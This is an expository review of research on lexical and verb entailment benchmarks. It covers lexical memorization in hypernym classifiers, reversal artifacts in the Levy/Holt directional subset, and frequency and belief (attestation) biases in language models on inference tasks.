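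Levy and colleagues also tried a kernel that includes *x*·*y*. Together with another nonlinear kernel, it lowered match error to 0.618 times recall, so many mismatched pairs were still accepted. Compared with the better of the two linear kernels, F1 rose from .769 to .859 on Baroni 2012 and from .665 to .687 on BLESS, but fell on Turney 2014 and Kotlerman 2010. They suspected that the vectors lack the necessary information. A sentence with "animals such as cats" adds one context to the vector for "animal" and another to the vector for "cat", but neither vector records that the two words occurred together.

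### The reply

In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) repeated the lexical split with more training data. They discarded only about 30% of the pairs, trained on roughly 90% of the rest, and found that performance did not fall dramatically. They suggest that the large drops in the earlier work came from its small training sets, since discarding half the pairs and dividing the rest equally leaves about a quarter for training.

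This is a good objection to comparing the BLESS scores of .960 and .665. The fall reflects the loss of training data as well as the loss of familiar words, so it doesn't measure memorization alone. The objection doesn't affect the match between the two .960 scores or the small gap between .665 and .637, because in each case the classifiers had the same training pairs.

Shwartz and colleagues also question whether "memorization" is the right description. "Device" is in their BLESS training data and "appliance" is in the test data, and the two words have similar vectors. A classifier could learn that words in that region of the vector space tend to be hypernyms, and this would also work for words it has never seen. Roller and Erk's findings support this reading. They looked up the words closest to what a classifier trained on concatenated vectors had learned about hypernyms, and few were in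 the dataset. The closest contexts were mostly phrases with "such as" and "including".

A classifier can learn what category words look like without learning the relation. Shwartz and colleagues added 139 mismatched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), to a BLESS test, and their best trained classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision over the 100 top-ranked pairs fell from .995 to .575. The same score rose slightly, from .818 to .882, for a measure that compares the two words' contexts without training on labeled pairs. The experiment used the original data split, so words like "animal" could have been in training. The result therefore doesn't show whether the classifier had memorized those words or recognized their region of the vector space. Either way, the classifier did not check whether the first word fitted the second.

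The reply therefore narrows the claim about memorizing particular words and strengthens the claim that these classifiers don't learn the relation. It also means that a lexical split alone is not enough. The split stops a classifier from reusing "animal", but a classifier that has learned to spot category words can still pass without comparing the two words in each pair, unless the test also contains mismatched pairs.

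Researchers usually choose a classifier's settings on a separate validation set. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* gives that set its own vocabulary too. If it shared words with the training set, researchers would choose settings that favor memorization and lower the test score.

### Models that read both words together

The kernel derivation applies to classifiers that add separate scores for two fixed vectors. It does not apply to ESIM, Decomposable Attention, or BERT and its successors, which can all compare "banana" with "animal". ESIM and Decomposable Attention match words across the two sentences, while in BERT and its successors each word's representation depends on the other words in the input.

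Whether a model learns to compare the two words depends on its training data. In SNLI, for example, the word "animal" is associated with entailment, so a model can use that word to predict the label without learning to make the comparison.

Pitarch, Bobed and colleagues (2024), in *Building MUSCLE, a Dataset for MUltilingual Semantic Classification of Links between Entities*, measured how far various word-pair datasets allow this shortcut. They call a word an indicator if at least 70% of its appearances in a given position have the same label, in both the training and the test data. In BLESS, 65.2% of test pairs consist only of indicators, and published models average an F1 of about .93. In CogALex-V, a harder dataset, the figures are 1.0% and .56. Across the datasets they examined, the share of indicator-only pairs correlated at .74 with the published scores. The datasets also differ in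 the relations they cover, so indicators may not explain the whole correlation.

The memorization problem that Shwartz and colleagues raised affects the experiments on MUSCLE. XLM-R, a pretrained multilingual model that reads both words at once, scored .745 on a random split and .663 on a split with no concepts shared between training and test data. However, the second split also separated the subject areas and had little more than half as much training data, so the drop can't be attributed to memorization alone.

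The mismatch test is easier to apply to newer models because it needs no access to their internals. In a word-swap benchmark, the entailment "A dog is on the porch" → "An animal is on the porch" needs to be paired with a non-entailment such as "A towel is on the porch" → "An animal is on the porch". A model that labels both as entailments is responding to "animal", or perhaps to the repeated words around it.

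A lexical split is harder to carry over. The Glockner set is nearly the opposite of one, since every replacement word had to occur in SNLI's training data. That choice kept unknown words from causing errors, but it also let a model use the label it had learned to associate with each word. A chat model trained on much of the web has already seen every common English word. If the prompt contains no solved examples, the model has no labeled items there to memorize, though it may still favor some words because of their frequency in pretraining.

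## Verb substitution: how a single verb reveals the direction of entailment

Entailment between verbs often holds in only one direction, as from "shopped in" to "went to", so some tests include each pair in both orders. Levy/Holt is the best-known dataset built this way. In the part of the dataset where direction matters most, the labels are perfectly balanced, yet a fine-tuned model can get a good part of its score from just one verb in each pair.

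### From questions to sentence pairs

A Levy/Holt item consists of two short statements that share their arguments (the people or things they are about) and differ in the predicate (the verb phrase that links the arguments). Levy and Dagan built the first version in *Annotating Relation Inference in Context via Question Answering* (2016). They wanted candidate pairs that didn't depend on any inference system. An earlier dataset had taken its pairs from a system called DIRT, so it contained none of the inferences that DIRT misses.

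The researchers began with 573 factual questions, such as "Which food is included in chocolate?" For this question, a program searched 63 million statements extracted from Google Books for ones that linked chocolate to a food with a different predicate. One match was "chocolate is made from the cocoa bean". If that statement answers the question, then in this context "is made from" entails "includes".

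Crowd workers judged whether each statement answered its question, but they saw the type of the answer instead of the answer itself, as in "[COUNTRY] invaded Ethiopia". This made them judge by the verb. Otherwise, someone who knows that Eritrea borders Ethiopia might accept "Eritrea invaded Ethiopia" as an answer to "Which country borders Ethiopia?", although Italy also invaded Ethiopia and has no border with it. Levy and Dagan kept the items on which at least four of five workers agreed, which left 3,147 entailments and 13,224 non-entailments. Levy and Dagan also annotated a sample themselves and agreed with 91.3% of the workers' positive labels.

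Holt (2019), in *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication*, got a much lower figure. Three annotators looked at 150 of the positive items without knowing which predicate was the premise, and chose between four answers:

- 42 entailments held only in the direction the dataset gave
- 49 held only in the opposite direction
- 37 held in both directions
- 22 held in neither

Only 79 of the 150 labels, or 53%, were right. The question format probably explains much of the gap between the two checks. In one item, the premise is "promotes sleep" and the hypothesis is "induces sleep", although only the reverse inference is safe. A person who is asked which hormone induces sleep would still accept "[HORMONE] promotes sleep" as an answer.

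Holt then had crowd workers relabel all the positive items in both directions. For instance, they judged whether a material "widely used in" medicine is "used in" medicine, and then the reverse. Workers had to score above 90% on test questions to take part. In a new sample, experts agreed with 95% of the judgments. The original negative items kept their labels and workers did not judge their reverses, so some pairs that now count as unrelated may hold in the other direction.

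Holt used the new judgments to separate out a directional subset of pairs that hold in one direction only. Each pair appears in it twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. A model that ignores order gives both versions the same score, so it accepts both or rejects both. In the data notes for *Learning Typed Entailment Graphs with Global Soft Constraints*, Hosseini, Chambers and colleagues (2018) point out that such a model's precision on these items is exactly 0.5. They also warn that the files list the hypothesis before the premise. Anyone who reads them in the usual order will have every label in the directional subset backwards.

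The test portion of this subset has 1,784 items. Researchers still use it with prompted models, for example in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) and *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023).

### Four groups and a common scale

In *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, Tianyi Li and colleagues used the reversed pairs to find out what fine-tuned models learn from Levy/Holt. They sorted the items into four groups:

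| Group | Example | Label | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional, true | shopped in → went to | entailment | 892 |
| Directional, false | went to → shopped in | non-entailment | 892 |
| Paraphrases | arrived at → got to | entailment | 1,939 |
| Unrelated | shopped in → fell ill in | non-entailment | 9,198 |

The first two groups make up Holt's directional subset. Li and colleagues call the other two the symmetric subset, because their answers are the same in both orders. They fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa-base on each subset. They put both statements into a sentence such as "John shopped in IKEA, which means that John went to IKEA" and trained the model to classify it as true or false.

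Comparing the subsets takes some care, because entailments make up half of the directional subset but only 22% of the full test set. The model gives each item a confidence score, and the tester chooses the threshold for a "yes". Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The area under the curve of precision against recall summarizes the model's performance across all thresholds. A random guesser's precision equals the share of entailments in the data, so it would get an area of about 0.50 on the directional subset and 0.22 on the full set.

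Li and colleagues corrected for this with a normalized AUC (area under the curve):

AUC_norm = (AUC_ξ − ξ) / (1 − ξ)

Here ξ is the precision of random guessing, and AUC_ξ is the area under the curve where precision is above ξ. The normalized score is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. It is 82.9% on the directional subset and 77.7% on the full set. The corresponding unadjusted areas, about 0.91 and 0.83, would have exaggerated the gap.

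### The hard subset that looked easy

Those two figures are RoBERTa-base's actual scores, and their order is the reverse of what we would expect. The directional subset should be the hardest part of Levy/Holt, since knowing that two verbs are related doesn't help there. The symmetric subset, on which RoBERTa-base scored 79.1%, should be easier because a model can do well on it by telling related verbs from unrelated ones.

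Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models. In the table, each of the first three columns gives the score of a model trained and tested on the same subset:

| Model | Directional | Symmetric | Full set | Trained on directional, tested on symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 82.9% | 79.1% | 77.7% | 9.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.1% | 90.1% | 83.7% | 2.6% |
| BERT-base | 75.7% | 67.5% | 62.4% | 4.4% |
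| BERT-large | 71.7% | 77.1% | 75.4% | 2.7% |

The odd ordering appears only in the two smaller models. In the larger models, the directional subset is the hardest, as expected, although 71% is still high for models that did badly on Li and colleagues' other tests of direction. The researchers ran three checks to find the source of the high scores.

In the most convincing of the three checks, they replaced every premise with the word "true" and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base again. This hypothesis-only model reached 48.9% on the directional subset. With no premise to reason from, it can only have used lexical artifacts. On the symmetric subset, the hypothesis-only score was more than 20 points lower, even though the full model did about equally well on both subsets.

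The RoBERTa-base model trained on the directional subset scored 9.9% on the symmetric one and 24.7% on the full set. Li and colleagues suggest that either the model had overfitted to the directional subset or the two subsets are different tasks for the model. The second explanation is quite plausible. Every pair in the directional subset is related, so a model trained there never has to learn to reject unrelated pairs such as "shopped in → fell ill in". Even a model that is excellent at judging the direction of entailment could fail on the symmetric subset for that reason.

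Training on the full set is more informative because it includes all the directional training items. The model trained this way scored 84.8% on the symmetric subset but 46.4% on the directional one, slightly below the model that wasn't given the premise. Whatever had produced the 82.9% mostly disappeared once the model also had to classify paraphrases and unrelated pairs.

Li and colleagues also trained models to tell paraphrases from directional pairs. A model sensitive to direction should be able to separate them because only the paraphrases hold both ways. RoBERTa-base scored 26.9% with true directional items and 45.8% with false ones. Li and colleagues then added a reversed copy of every prompt, such as "John went to IKEA, which means that John shopped in IKEA", which made a directional judgment impossible. The scores fell to 19.8% and 35.6%, a loss of 7 to 10 points, so most of the performance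 didn't depend on direction. Paraphrases are more alike than "shopped in" and "went to" are, and a model can use that similarity regardless of order.

A bug had already produced a rough version of this experiment. In the original code for the fine-tuning method, missing negations effectively turned two prompts into reversed versions of two others. Fixing the bug raised the score on the full set only from 75.3% to 77.7%.

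In the third check, the false directional items are the true ones reversed, so with paired prompts the two comparisons should be the same task. Yet one score is 19.8% and the other 35.6%, and the same comparison scores higher in all four models. Either the paired prompts didn't fully hide which statement was the premise, or the results are very noisy. Noise is certainly part of the reason. BERT-large did 9.4 points *better* on one comparison when the order was hidden, which Li and colleagues attribute to instability on small training sets. The drop of 7 to 10 points is therefore only a rough measure of how much RoBERTa-base had learned about direction.

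### Why reversing every pair leaves a cue

Li and colleagues didn't identify the artifact behind the 48.9%, and they say such artifacts are difficult to find by inspection. The way the subset is built suggests a candidate, but they did not test it directly.

Take three predicates that run from specific to general: "sprinted to", "ran to" and "went to". They give three pairs, and reversing each one produces six items:

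| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| sprinted to | ran to | yes |
| ran to | sprinted to | no |
| ran to | went to | yes |
| went to | ran to | no |
| sprinted to | went to | yes |
| went to | sprinted to | no |

The labels are balanced, and every predicate occurs as often in the premise as in the hypothesis. But the answer is always yes when the hypothesis is "went to" and always no when it is "sprinted to". Only "ran to" appears with both answers. Someone who guesses on "ran to" will therefore average five out of six without reading any premises.

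The same thing happens in any set of this kind. Suppose a predicate *v* is the general member of *a* pairs and the specific member of *b* pairs. As a hypothesis it then has the answer "yes" *a* times and "no" *b* times, and the best rule that looks only at the hypothesis gets the larger of the two right. With *N* pairs, and so 2*N* items, the accuracy of that rule is

Σ max(*a*, *b*) / 2*N*,

where the sum runs over all the predicates. It would be 50% only if every predicate were general exactly as often as it was specific. That can't happen if the labels are consistent, because some predicate has to be at the top, with nothing more general above it in the set. Reversing the pairs removes the advantage of always giving the same answer, but it is also what ties general verbs to "yes" and specific verbs to "no".

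The hypothesis-only scores fit this account. In the symmetric subset, a pair has the same label in both orders, so the generality of the hypothesis shouldn't predict the answer, and the hypothesis-only model did much worse there. Other artifacts are still possible. The 573 original questions produced over 16,000 items, about 29 per question, so the same question predicate recurs often. If items from one question appear in both training and test data, a model can also memorize the usual label for that predicate.

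RoBERTa-base had only 502 directional items to train on, so its training data probably lacked many of the test predicates, but the model may not have needed them. Adding "widely" to "used in" makes a claim more specific, so "widely" in a hypothesis suggests "no". "Can" often makes a claim weaker, so it suggests "yes". For example, a disease that "causes" fever "can present with" fever, but the reverse doesn't follow. A pretrained model could apply these cues to predicates that weren't in its fine-tuning data, much as the classifiers in the previous section recognized unfamiliar category words.

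A model that reads both verbs could score even higher without learning which predicates entail which. It could rank predicates by generality and answer "yes" whenever the hypothesis ranks higher than the premise. This would get all six items above right. If it ranked "went to" as more general than "phoned", it would also accept "John phoned IKEA, so John went to IKEA". The directional subset would not reveal this mistake because it has no unrelated pairs.

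To judge the direction of entailment between two related verbs, a model has to know which one is more general, so ranking the verbs by generality is part of the skill. A model takes a shortcut when it answers from one verb alone.

### The unmeasured skill

Li and colleagues warn that normalized AUC values can be compared but not added or subtracted, so the gap between RoBERTa-base's 82.9% and the hypothesis-only model's 48.9% doesn't mean that RoBERTa-base has 34 points' worth of directional skill. A model with perfect command of direction would score 100%, and the hypothesis-only model would still get 48.9% on the same items. Subtracting would credit the perfect model with only 51 points of directional skill, even though its whole score came from that skill. The same item can be solvable either by understanding direction or from the hypothesis alone, and the scores don't show which way a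 model used.

The hypothesis-only model is also an imperfect measure of the artifacts, because it misses any that involve the premise, including the ranking shortcut. Li and colleagues accept that their experiments can't settle whether fine-tuned models understand direction, and they built a new benchmark from news text, BoOQA, to get a cleaner answer. They also acknowledge that they tested only RoBERTa and BERT because they lacked the computing resources for models the size of GPT-3. The title of their paper is therefore broader than their evidence, which does show that a high score on the directional subset, from a model fine-tuned on it, is not good evidence of directional inference.

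### SherLIiC and ANT

Two other datasets test predicates in a similar way. Schmitt and Schütze (2019), in *SherLIiC*, wanted one on which word similarity would be of little use. (They also devised the fine-tuning method that Li and colleagues used.) They extracted verb phrases from a large web corpus, keeping those that linked two entities listed in Freebase, a database of people, places, organizations and the like. They replaced the entities with types, as in "location is annexing location", and looked for pairs of predicates that held between many of the same entities. One requirement for a premise A and hypothesis B was

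P(B | A) / P(B) ≥ 1,000,

so that knowing A made B at least a thousand times more likely. This ratio is the same if A and B change places. It can find related predicates, but it can't tell which one entails the other.

The search produced about 960,000 candidates. Schmitt and Schütze gave crowd workers a random sample of 5,267, presenting each premise as a fact and asking whether it was certain that the hypothesis also held. For example, if one location is annexing another, workers might judge whether the first is certainly taking control of the second, or whether the first is certainly bordered by the second. Removing the incomprehensible items left 3,985, a third of which were entailments. ESIM, trained on MultiNLI, barely did better than a program that always answered "yes", with an F1 of .531 against .499.

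Li and colleagues preferred Levy/Holt for their experiments because it contains items together with their reverses, which they needed to isolate direction. They also used SherLIiC to test how well training transfers. RoBERTa-base scored 59.5% on SherLIiC after training on the full Levy/Holt set, compared with 51.5% after training on SherLIiC itself. The model must have learned something transferable from Levy/Holt, which may well have been a better sense of which predicates are related, since paraphrases and unrelated pairs make up most of the training data.

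ANT is newer and includes both directions. *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made. Experts grouped predicates into clusters of paraphrases and decided which clusters entail which. A program then used WordNet and other dictionaries to expand these decisions into thousands of questions. For example, one question is whether an audience that applauded a comedian also observed the comedian (yes), and another is the reverse (no). The directional subset has 2,930 items, half of them entailments.

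McKenna and colleagues consider ANT an improvement on Levy/Holt, and expert judgments should make its labels more reliable. But those judgments don't remove the cue from reversed pairs, and expanding clusters into pairs could strengthen it. Suppose a cluster of five specific predicates entails a cluster of four general ones. The program can turn this one decision into 20 entailments and 20 reversed non-entailments. Each general predicate is the hypothesis in five entailments and no non-entailments, so a model fine-tuned on some of these items could label many of the others from the hypothesis alone. Anyone planning to fine-tune on ANT should run a hypothesis-only baseline first.

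This wasn't a concern for McKenna and colleagues' own experiments, because their systems didn't train on labeled items. They used entailment graphs, which infer entailments from how predicates and entities occur together in a large body of text. Their best graph had a normalized AUC of 25.9% on ANT's directional subset and 13.5% on Levy/Holt's. Part of the gap from RoBERTa-base's 82.9% is due to coverage, since a graph can't score a predicate it has no entry for. But the graphs also had no labels from which to learn that the answer is usually "yes" when the verb is "went to".

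## Word frequency and remembered facts: cues models bring from pretraining

Reversing the pairs in Levy/Holt leaves a cue in the hypothesis, but a model has to train on labeled items to learn that "went to" usually means the answer is "yes". A prompted model gets a handful of solved examples at most. It can still answer some items correctly without comparing the meanings of the two verbs, by using two cues from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. These cues are how common each verb is and whether the hypothesis states a fact that appeared in the pretraining text.

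*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* reports the clearest experiments on both cues. In 2023, McKenna and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on Levy/Holt's directional subset. All three models are now far out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the method still applies.

### Two rules that ignore the meaning

The frequency rule is to ignore names and answer "yes" if the hypothesis is more common than the premise. It often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and most entailments in these datasets run from specific to general. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is the more common predicate. If the premise and hypothesis are swapped, the hypothesis is the rarer statement, so the rule gives "no", which is again correct.

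A model following the belief rule answers "yes" whenever it believes the hypothesis, meaning only that it answers "true" when asked about the hypothesis by itself. The rule gives the right answer for "Geysers are common to New Zealand" followed by "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but it would give the same answer if the premise were unrelated. McKenna and colleagues call reliance on this rule attestation bias, because the answer depends on whether the training text attests the hypothesis.

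The researchers couldn't look up either cue in the models' training data, which was secret or too large to search. To measure belief, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. To measure frequency, they used Google's word counts for books, averaged over the years 1950 to 2019, and set aside the third of the items with the smallest frequency difference between premise and hypothesis. The prompts for the inference task included four solved examples with explanations. Without these examples, LLaMA and PaLM scored close to chance.

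### Unrelated premises

A model that answers "yes" to a true hypothesis may have inferred it from the premise or remembered it. To distinguish the two, McKenna and colleagues replaced the predicate of each premise with a random one that takes the same kinds of arguments. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the new premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. The hypothesis is still true, but "yes" is now an error because the premise no longer entails it.

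GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "yes" to 41.3% of the items whose hypothesis it had labeled true and to 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so later training to follow instructions can't have caused the effect.

Some of the answers counted as errors were correct, because a random premise sometimes entails the hypothesis by accident. When the researchers inspected the new items, they found that 9.6% were true entailments and another 3.8% were unclear. The true entailments could be a much larger share of the "yes" answers. If they were spread evenly and GPT-3.5 accepted them all, its error rates on the remaining items would be about 35% and 10%, and the accidental entailments would be making the effect look smaller than it is. They could exaggerate the effect only if they fell mostly on believed hypotheses. This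 may happen to some extent, since a vague statement is both easier to entail and more likely to be true, but the imbalance would have to be extreme to produce the whole gap.

Adding the instruction "Ignore the veracity of these statements" to the prompt barely helped. GPT-3.5's two error rates were then 39.0% and 17.6%, and their ratio was still 2.2.

### Changing the names

If a model is recalling facts, changing the names in a sentence should affect its answers. The names don't affect the correct label in Levy/Holt. If "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", the same inference holds for any other place and food. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", with real but rare names, or with common ones.

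GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3% with the original names to 75.7% with labels, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common names. Common names lowered LLaMA's recall by 14.7 points and PaLM's by 23.8.

These losses overstate the drop in accuracy. Because half of the items are entailments, accuracy can be calculated from the published precision and recall. For GPT-3.5, it is about 68% with the original names and 65% with common ones. The model mainly answered "yes" less often, to 40% of the items instead of 74%. Familiar facts had made it more likely to accept both true and false entailments. LLaMA's accuracy fell by less than 4 points and PaLM's by about 8.

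Common names reduced recall more than rare names did in all three models. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more a model's training data covers something, the worse the model is at drawing new inferences about it. The belief rule would also explain the difference. The training data contains enough about Helsinki for a model to rate it unlikely that the city exports Granny Smith apples, but probably too little about Sloterdijk, a district of Amsterdam, for a model to predict whether it exports oatmeal cookies.

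### Consistent and adversarial items

To see how the cues affect a benchmark score, the researchers divided the original, unaltered items into a consistent subset, where a cue gives the correct label, and an adversarial subset, where it gives the wrong one. "Google bought YouTube" followed by "Google owns YouTube" is consistent with belief, because the hypothesis is true and the label is entailment. "Apple owns Samsung" followed by "Apple bought Samsung" is also consistent, because the hypothesis is false and the label is non-entailment. Reversing either pair changes the label but not the truth of the hypothesis, so the new item is adversarial.

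The scores are normalized AUC, with random guessing at 0%:

| Model | Belief, consistent | Belief, adversarial | Frequency, consistent | Frequency, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5% | 8.1% | 42.1% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0% | 10.8% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1% | 31.5% | 63.3% | 53.0% |

GPT-3.5 appears to recognize entailment well on one part of the data but performs close to chance on the other. The frequency gaps are much smaller, about 10 points for each model. McKenna and colleagues suggest that this is partly because book counts only roughly estimate how often a predicate occurs in the models' training data.

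GPT-3.5's 74-point belief gap may be too large, because the same model supplied both the beliefs and the answers. A quirk that makes it respond "true" to a certain wording could also make it respond "entailment". When the researchers instead used a majority vote of the three models to decide which hypotheses were believed, GPT-3.5's gap fell to 47 points (70.8% versus 23.5%), while the gaps for LLaMA and PaLM grew slightly. In a briefer test without solved examples, GPT-4 also did substantially worse on the adversarial items for both cues.

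### How much each cue can add to a score

How much a cue inflates the total score depends on how often the cue is right, as well as on the size of the gap. For GPT-3.5, 947 items were consistent with belief and 837 were adversarial, so someone who followed the belief rule on every item would get 53% right, barely better than chance. The rate is this low because of the reversed pairs. Google did buy YouTube and does own it, so someone following the rule would answer "yes" in both directions and be right once. On this dataset, belief raises a model's score on some items and lowers it on nearly as many others. A model that stopped using belief might well score higher overall.

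Frequency is a better guide. Of the items with a clear difference in frequency, 972 were consistent and 220 adversarial, so the frequency rule, which needs only word counts, gets 82% of them right. If it guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 71% on the whole directional subset. That is higher than the accuracy of LLaMA (67%) and GPT-3.5 (68%) but lower than that of PaLM (74%), all calculated from precision and recall as before.

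Reversing the pairs doesn't weaken this rule, because exchanging the statements flips both the frequency comparison and the label. The rule is also much more useful on word-swap items than on ordinary ones. In RTE-1, an older NLI dataset with longer and more varied sentences, it was right on 286 items and wrong on 247, an accuracy of only 54%.

### Frequency in newer models and training data

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, looked for the same pattern in four datasets. They averaged the frequency of the verbs in each statement, using a library that combines word counts from several kinds of text:

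| Dataset | Entailment: premise | Entailment: hypothesis | Non-entailment: premise | Non-entailment: hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy/Holt | 9.97 | 24.29 | 8.38 | 6.53 |
| RTE | 60.89 | 62.24 | 73.01 | 60.09 |
| MultiNLI | 69.30 | 72.71 | 69.10 | 65.80 |
| Entailment graphs | 36.05 | 209.1 | 109.35 | 32.84 |

In every dataset, the hypothesis has the more common verbs when the label is entailment, and the premise does otherwise, but the size of the difference varies greatly. In MultiNLI the verbs of an entailed hypothesis are only 5% more frequent than those of its premise, while in Levy/Holt they are 2.4 times as frequent. The ratio is almost six in the last row, a training set that researchers generated from entailment graphs.

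Cheng, Wang and Steedman then split Levy/Holt's directional items into consistent and adversarial subsets and tested four models before and after fine-tuning them on the entailment-graph data. Their scores appear to be ordinary AUC values, with chance at about 50, so they aren't comparable with the normalized ones above.

| Model | Consistent | Adversarial | Consistent, after fine-tuning | Adversarial, after fine-tuning |
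|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.31 | 57.23 | 83.61 | 58.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.51 | 64.99 | 80.80 | 62.18 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.00 | 61.74 | 85.20 | 62.50 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.25 | 70.55 | 85.25 | 69.67 |

LLaMA-3-70B scored highest before fine-tuning but also had the widest gap, 13.7 points, so the larger model was no less sensitive to frequency.

Fine-tuning widened the gap for LLaMA-3-8B from 12 points to 23. Its score rose by 11 points on the consistent items, where the more common verb reveals the answer, but by less than one point on the adversarial items. If consistent items are as common here as they were in the 2023 counts, the overall score would make it look as if the model had become much better at inference.

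Cheng, Wang and Steedman go further and say that fine-tuning makes models worse at inferring a rarer statement from a more common one. The table gives little support for this, since the adversarial scores changed by between −2.8 and +1.6 points. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on the other datasets gives better evidence. Its adversarial score fell by 4.3 points after training on RTE and by 2.8 after training on MultiNLI, and its score on the consistent items didn't improve in either case.

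### Is frequency fair evidence?

There is a reasonable case for letting a model use frequency. In WordNet, verb hypernyms are on average about three times as frequent as their hyponyms (12.18 versus 4.13). People use "talk" more often than "whisper" because it can describe whispering and much else. A reader who saw an unfamiliar verb paired with a familiar one could sensibly guess that the unfamiliar verb was more specific. On Levy/Holt, that guess would be right more than four times out of five when the frequencies differ clearly.

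But a test of verb meaning is supposed to measure whether the model knows what the verbs mean, and a correct guess from frequency earns the same credit as knowledge. Frequency also doesn't indicate whether two verbs are related at all. McKenna and colleagues checked this with the random premises, replacing names with labels such as "location X" so that the models had few facts to recall. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "yes" when the hypothesis was the more frequent statement. Accidental entailments probably account for some of that difference, since a random premise is most likely to entail a hypothesis that is common and general. The rest is an error that knowledge of hypernyms would not justify.

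The gap between consistent and adversarial items reflects more than reliance on frequency, though. When the general verb is rarer than the specific one, it is often a formal word, such as "acquire" compared with "buy". Many people use such pairs almost interchangeably, which makes it harder to say which verb entails the other.

Doubtful labels also make up a larger share of the adversarial subset than of the consistent one. If two verbs are really paraphrases, but the dataset records an inference in only one direction, frequency will agree with the recorded direction about half the time. Suppose 60 of the 1,192 items came from such pairs. About 30 would land in each subset, making up 3% of the consistent items and 14% of the adversarial ones. A model with perfect knowledge of verbs would then show a frequency gap too. Nobody has relabeled the 220 adversarial items to find out how many are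 sound, though it would not take long.

### Fixes that strengthen the other cue

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to train models not to rely on the belief cue. They used entailment graphs to generate training items whose hypotheses are false but follow from their premises, as "Helsinki controls Peru" follows from "Helsinki annexed Peru". Recalling facts doesn't help with these items. According to Cheng, Wang and Steedman, fine-tuning on them made models substantially better at inference and less likely to hallucinate, which here means to accept hypotheses that don't follow.

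The same training data widened the frequency gap in the later experiments. The verbs in its entailed hypotheses are far more common than those in their premises, so a model that can no longer use remembered facts can learn to rely on verb frequency instead.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* takes the opposite approach and makes use of the belief cue. Its method has a language model rewrite the premise as several similar true statements, checks whether each one entails the matching hypothesis, and combines the answers. For instance, to test whether owning a company or a property entails having bought it, the method might use the facts that Disney owns Pixar and that Disney owns Disneyland. Disney bought Pixar but built Disneyland, so a model that judges only by whether the hypothesis is true will accept the first inference and reject the second. The mixed answers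 correctly suggest that owning doesn't entail buying. If all the examples happened to be purchases, the method would give the wrong answer.

In the 2023 experiments, hiding the names weakened the belief cue but strengthened the frequency cue. GPT-3.5's belief gap fell from 74 points to 48, while the average frequency gap across the three models grew from about 10 points to 16. McKenna and colleagues suggest that models use remembered facts when they can and otherwise rely more on the predicates. Anyone who reports a fix for one cue should therefore also report the gap for the other.

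### Rare words in other tests

Two studies from 2026 replaced common words with rarer ones in tests of other skills. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerated a grammar benchmark with common words and with very rare ones, which occur at most about once in six million words. Each test item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, and the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. Across seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families, accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with the rare words than with the common ones.

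The losses were larger where the answer depends on knowing a particular word. "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical, but replacing "lugged" with "lolled" makes it ungrammatical, which only someone who knows both verbs can tell. Rare words had little effect on agreement, as in "this book" and "these books", where the form of the words gives the answer. Entailment between verbs depends on knowledge of particular words, so it belongs with the cases that had larger losses. But FreqBLiMP tests grammar rather than inference, and it doesn't test the frequency rule because both sentences in a pair come from the same frequency band.

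Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, found larger effects. They replaced nouns and verbs with WordNet synonyms, which were mostly rarer in the public training data of the two model families they tested, OLMo and Pythia. On COPA, a test that asks which of two causes or effects is more plausible, OLMo 7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 65%; guessing would score 50%. On COPA and two other tests that draw on meaning and general knowledge, accuracy fell by between 16% and 27.5% relative to its original value, compared with 7% to 16% on grammar tests.

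In Ruzzetti and colleagues' tests, OLMo 7B's score on whether a noun agrees with its determiner fell from 94.7% to 83.1%, while scores on the same skill hardly changed in White and Arase's tests. The difference may be due to how the replacement words were chosen. White and Arase matched each new word to the grammatical requirements of its sentence, whereas Ruzzetti and colleagues used WordNet, which groups words by meaning, so a synonym can fit the meaning but not the grammar. Some of the drop they report may therefore come from bad swaps, although a language model rated about 95% of a sample of swaps as preserving meaning.

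### Frontier and reasoning models

No Levy/Holt results that split the items by frequency or belief have turned up for the frontier or reasoning models of 2026. The closest test of word relations, *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, includes GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, but it uses definitions rather than sentences and turns reasoning off to keep the models comparable.

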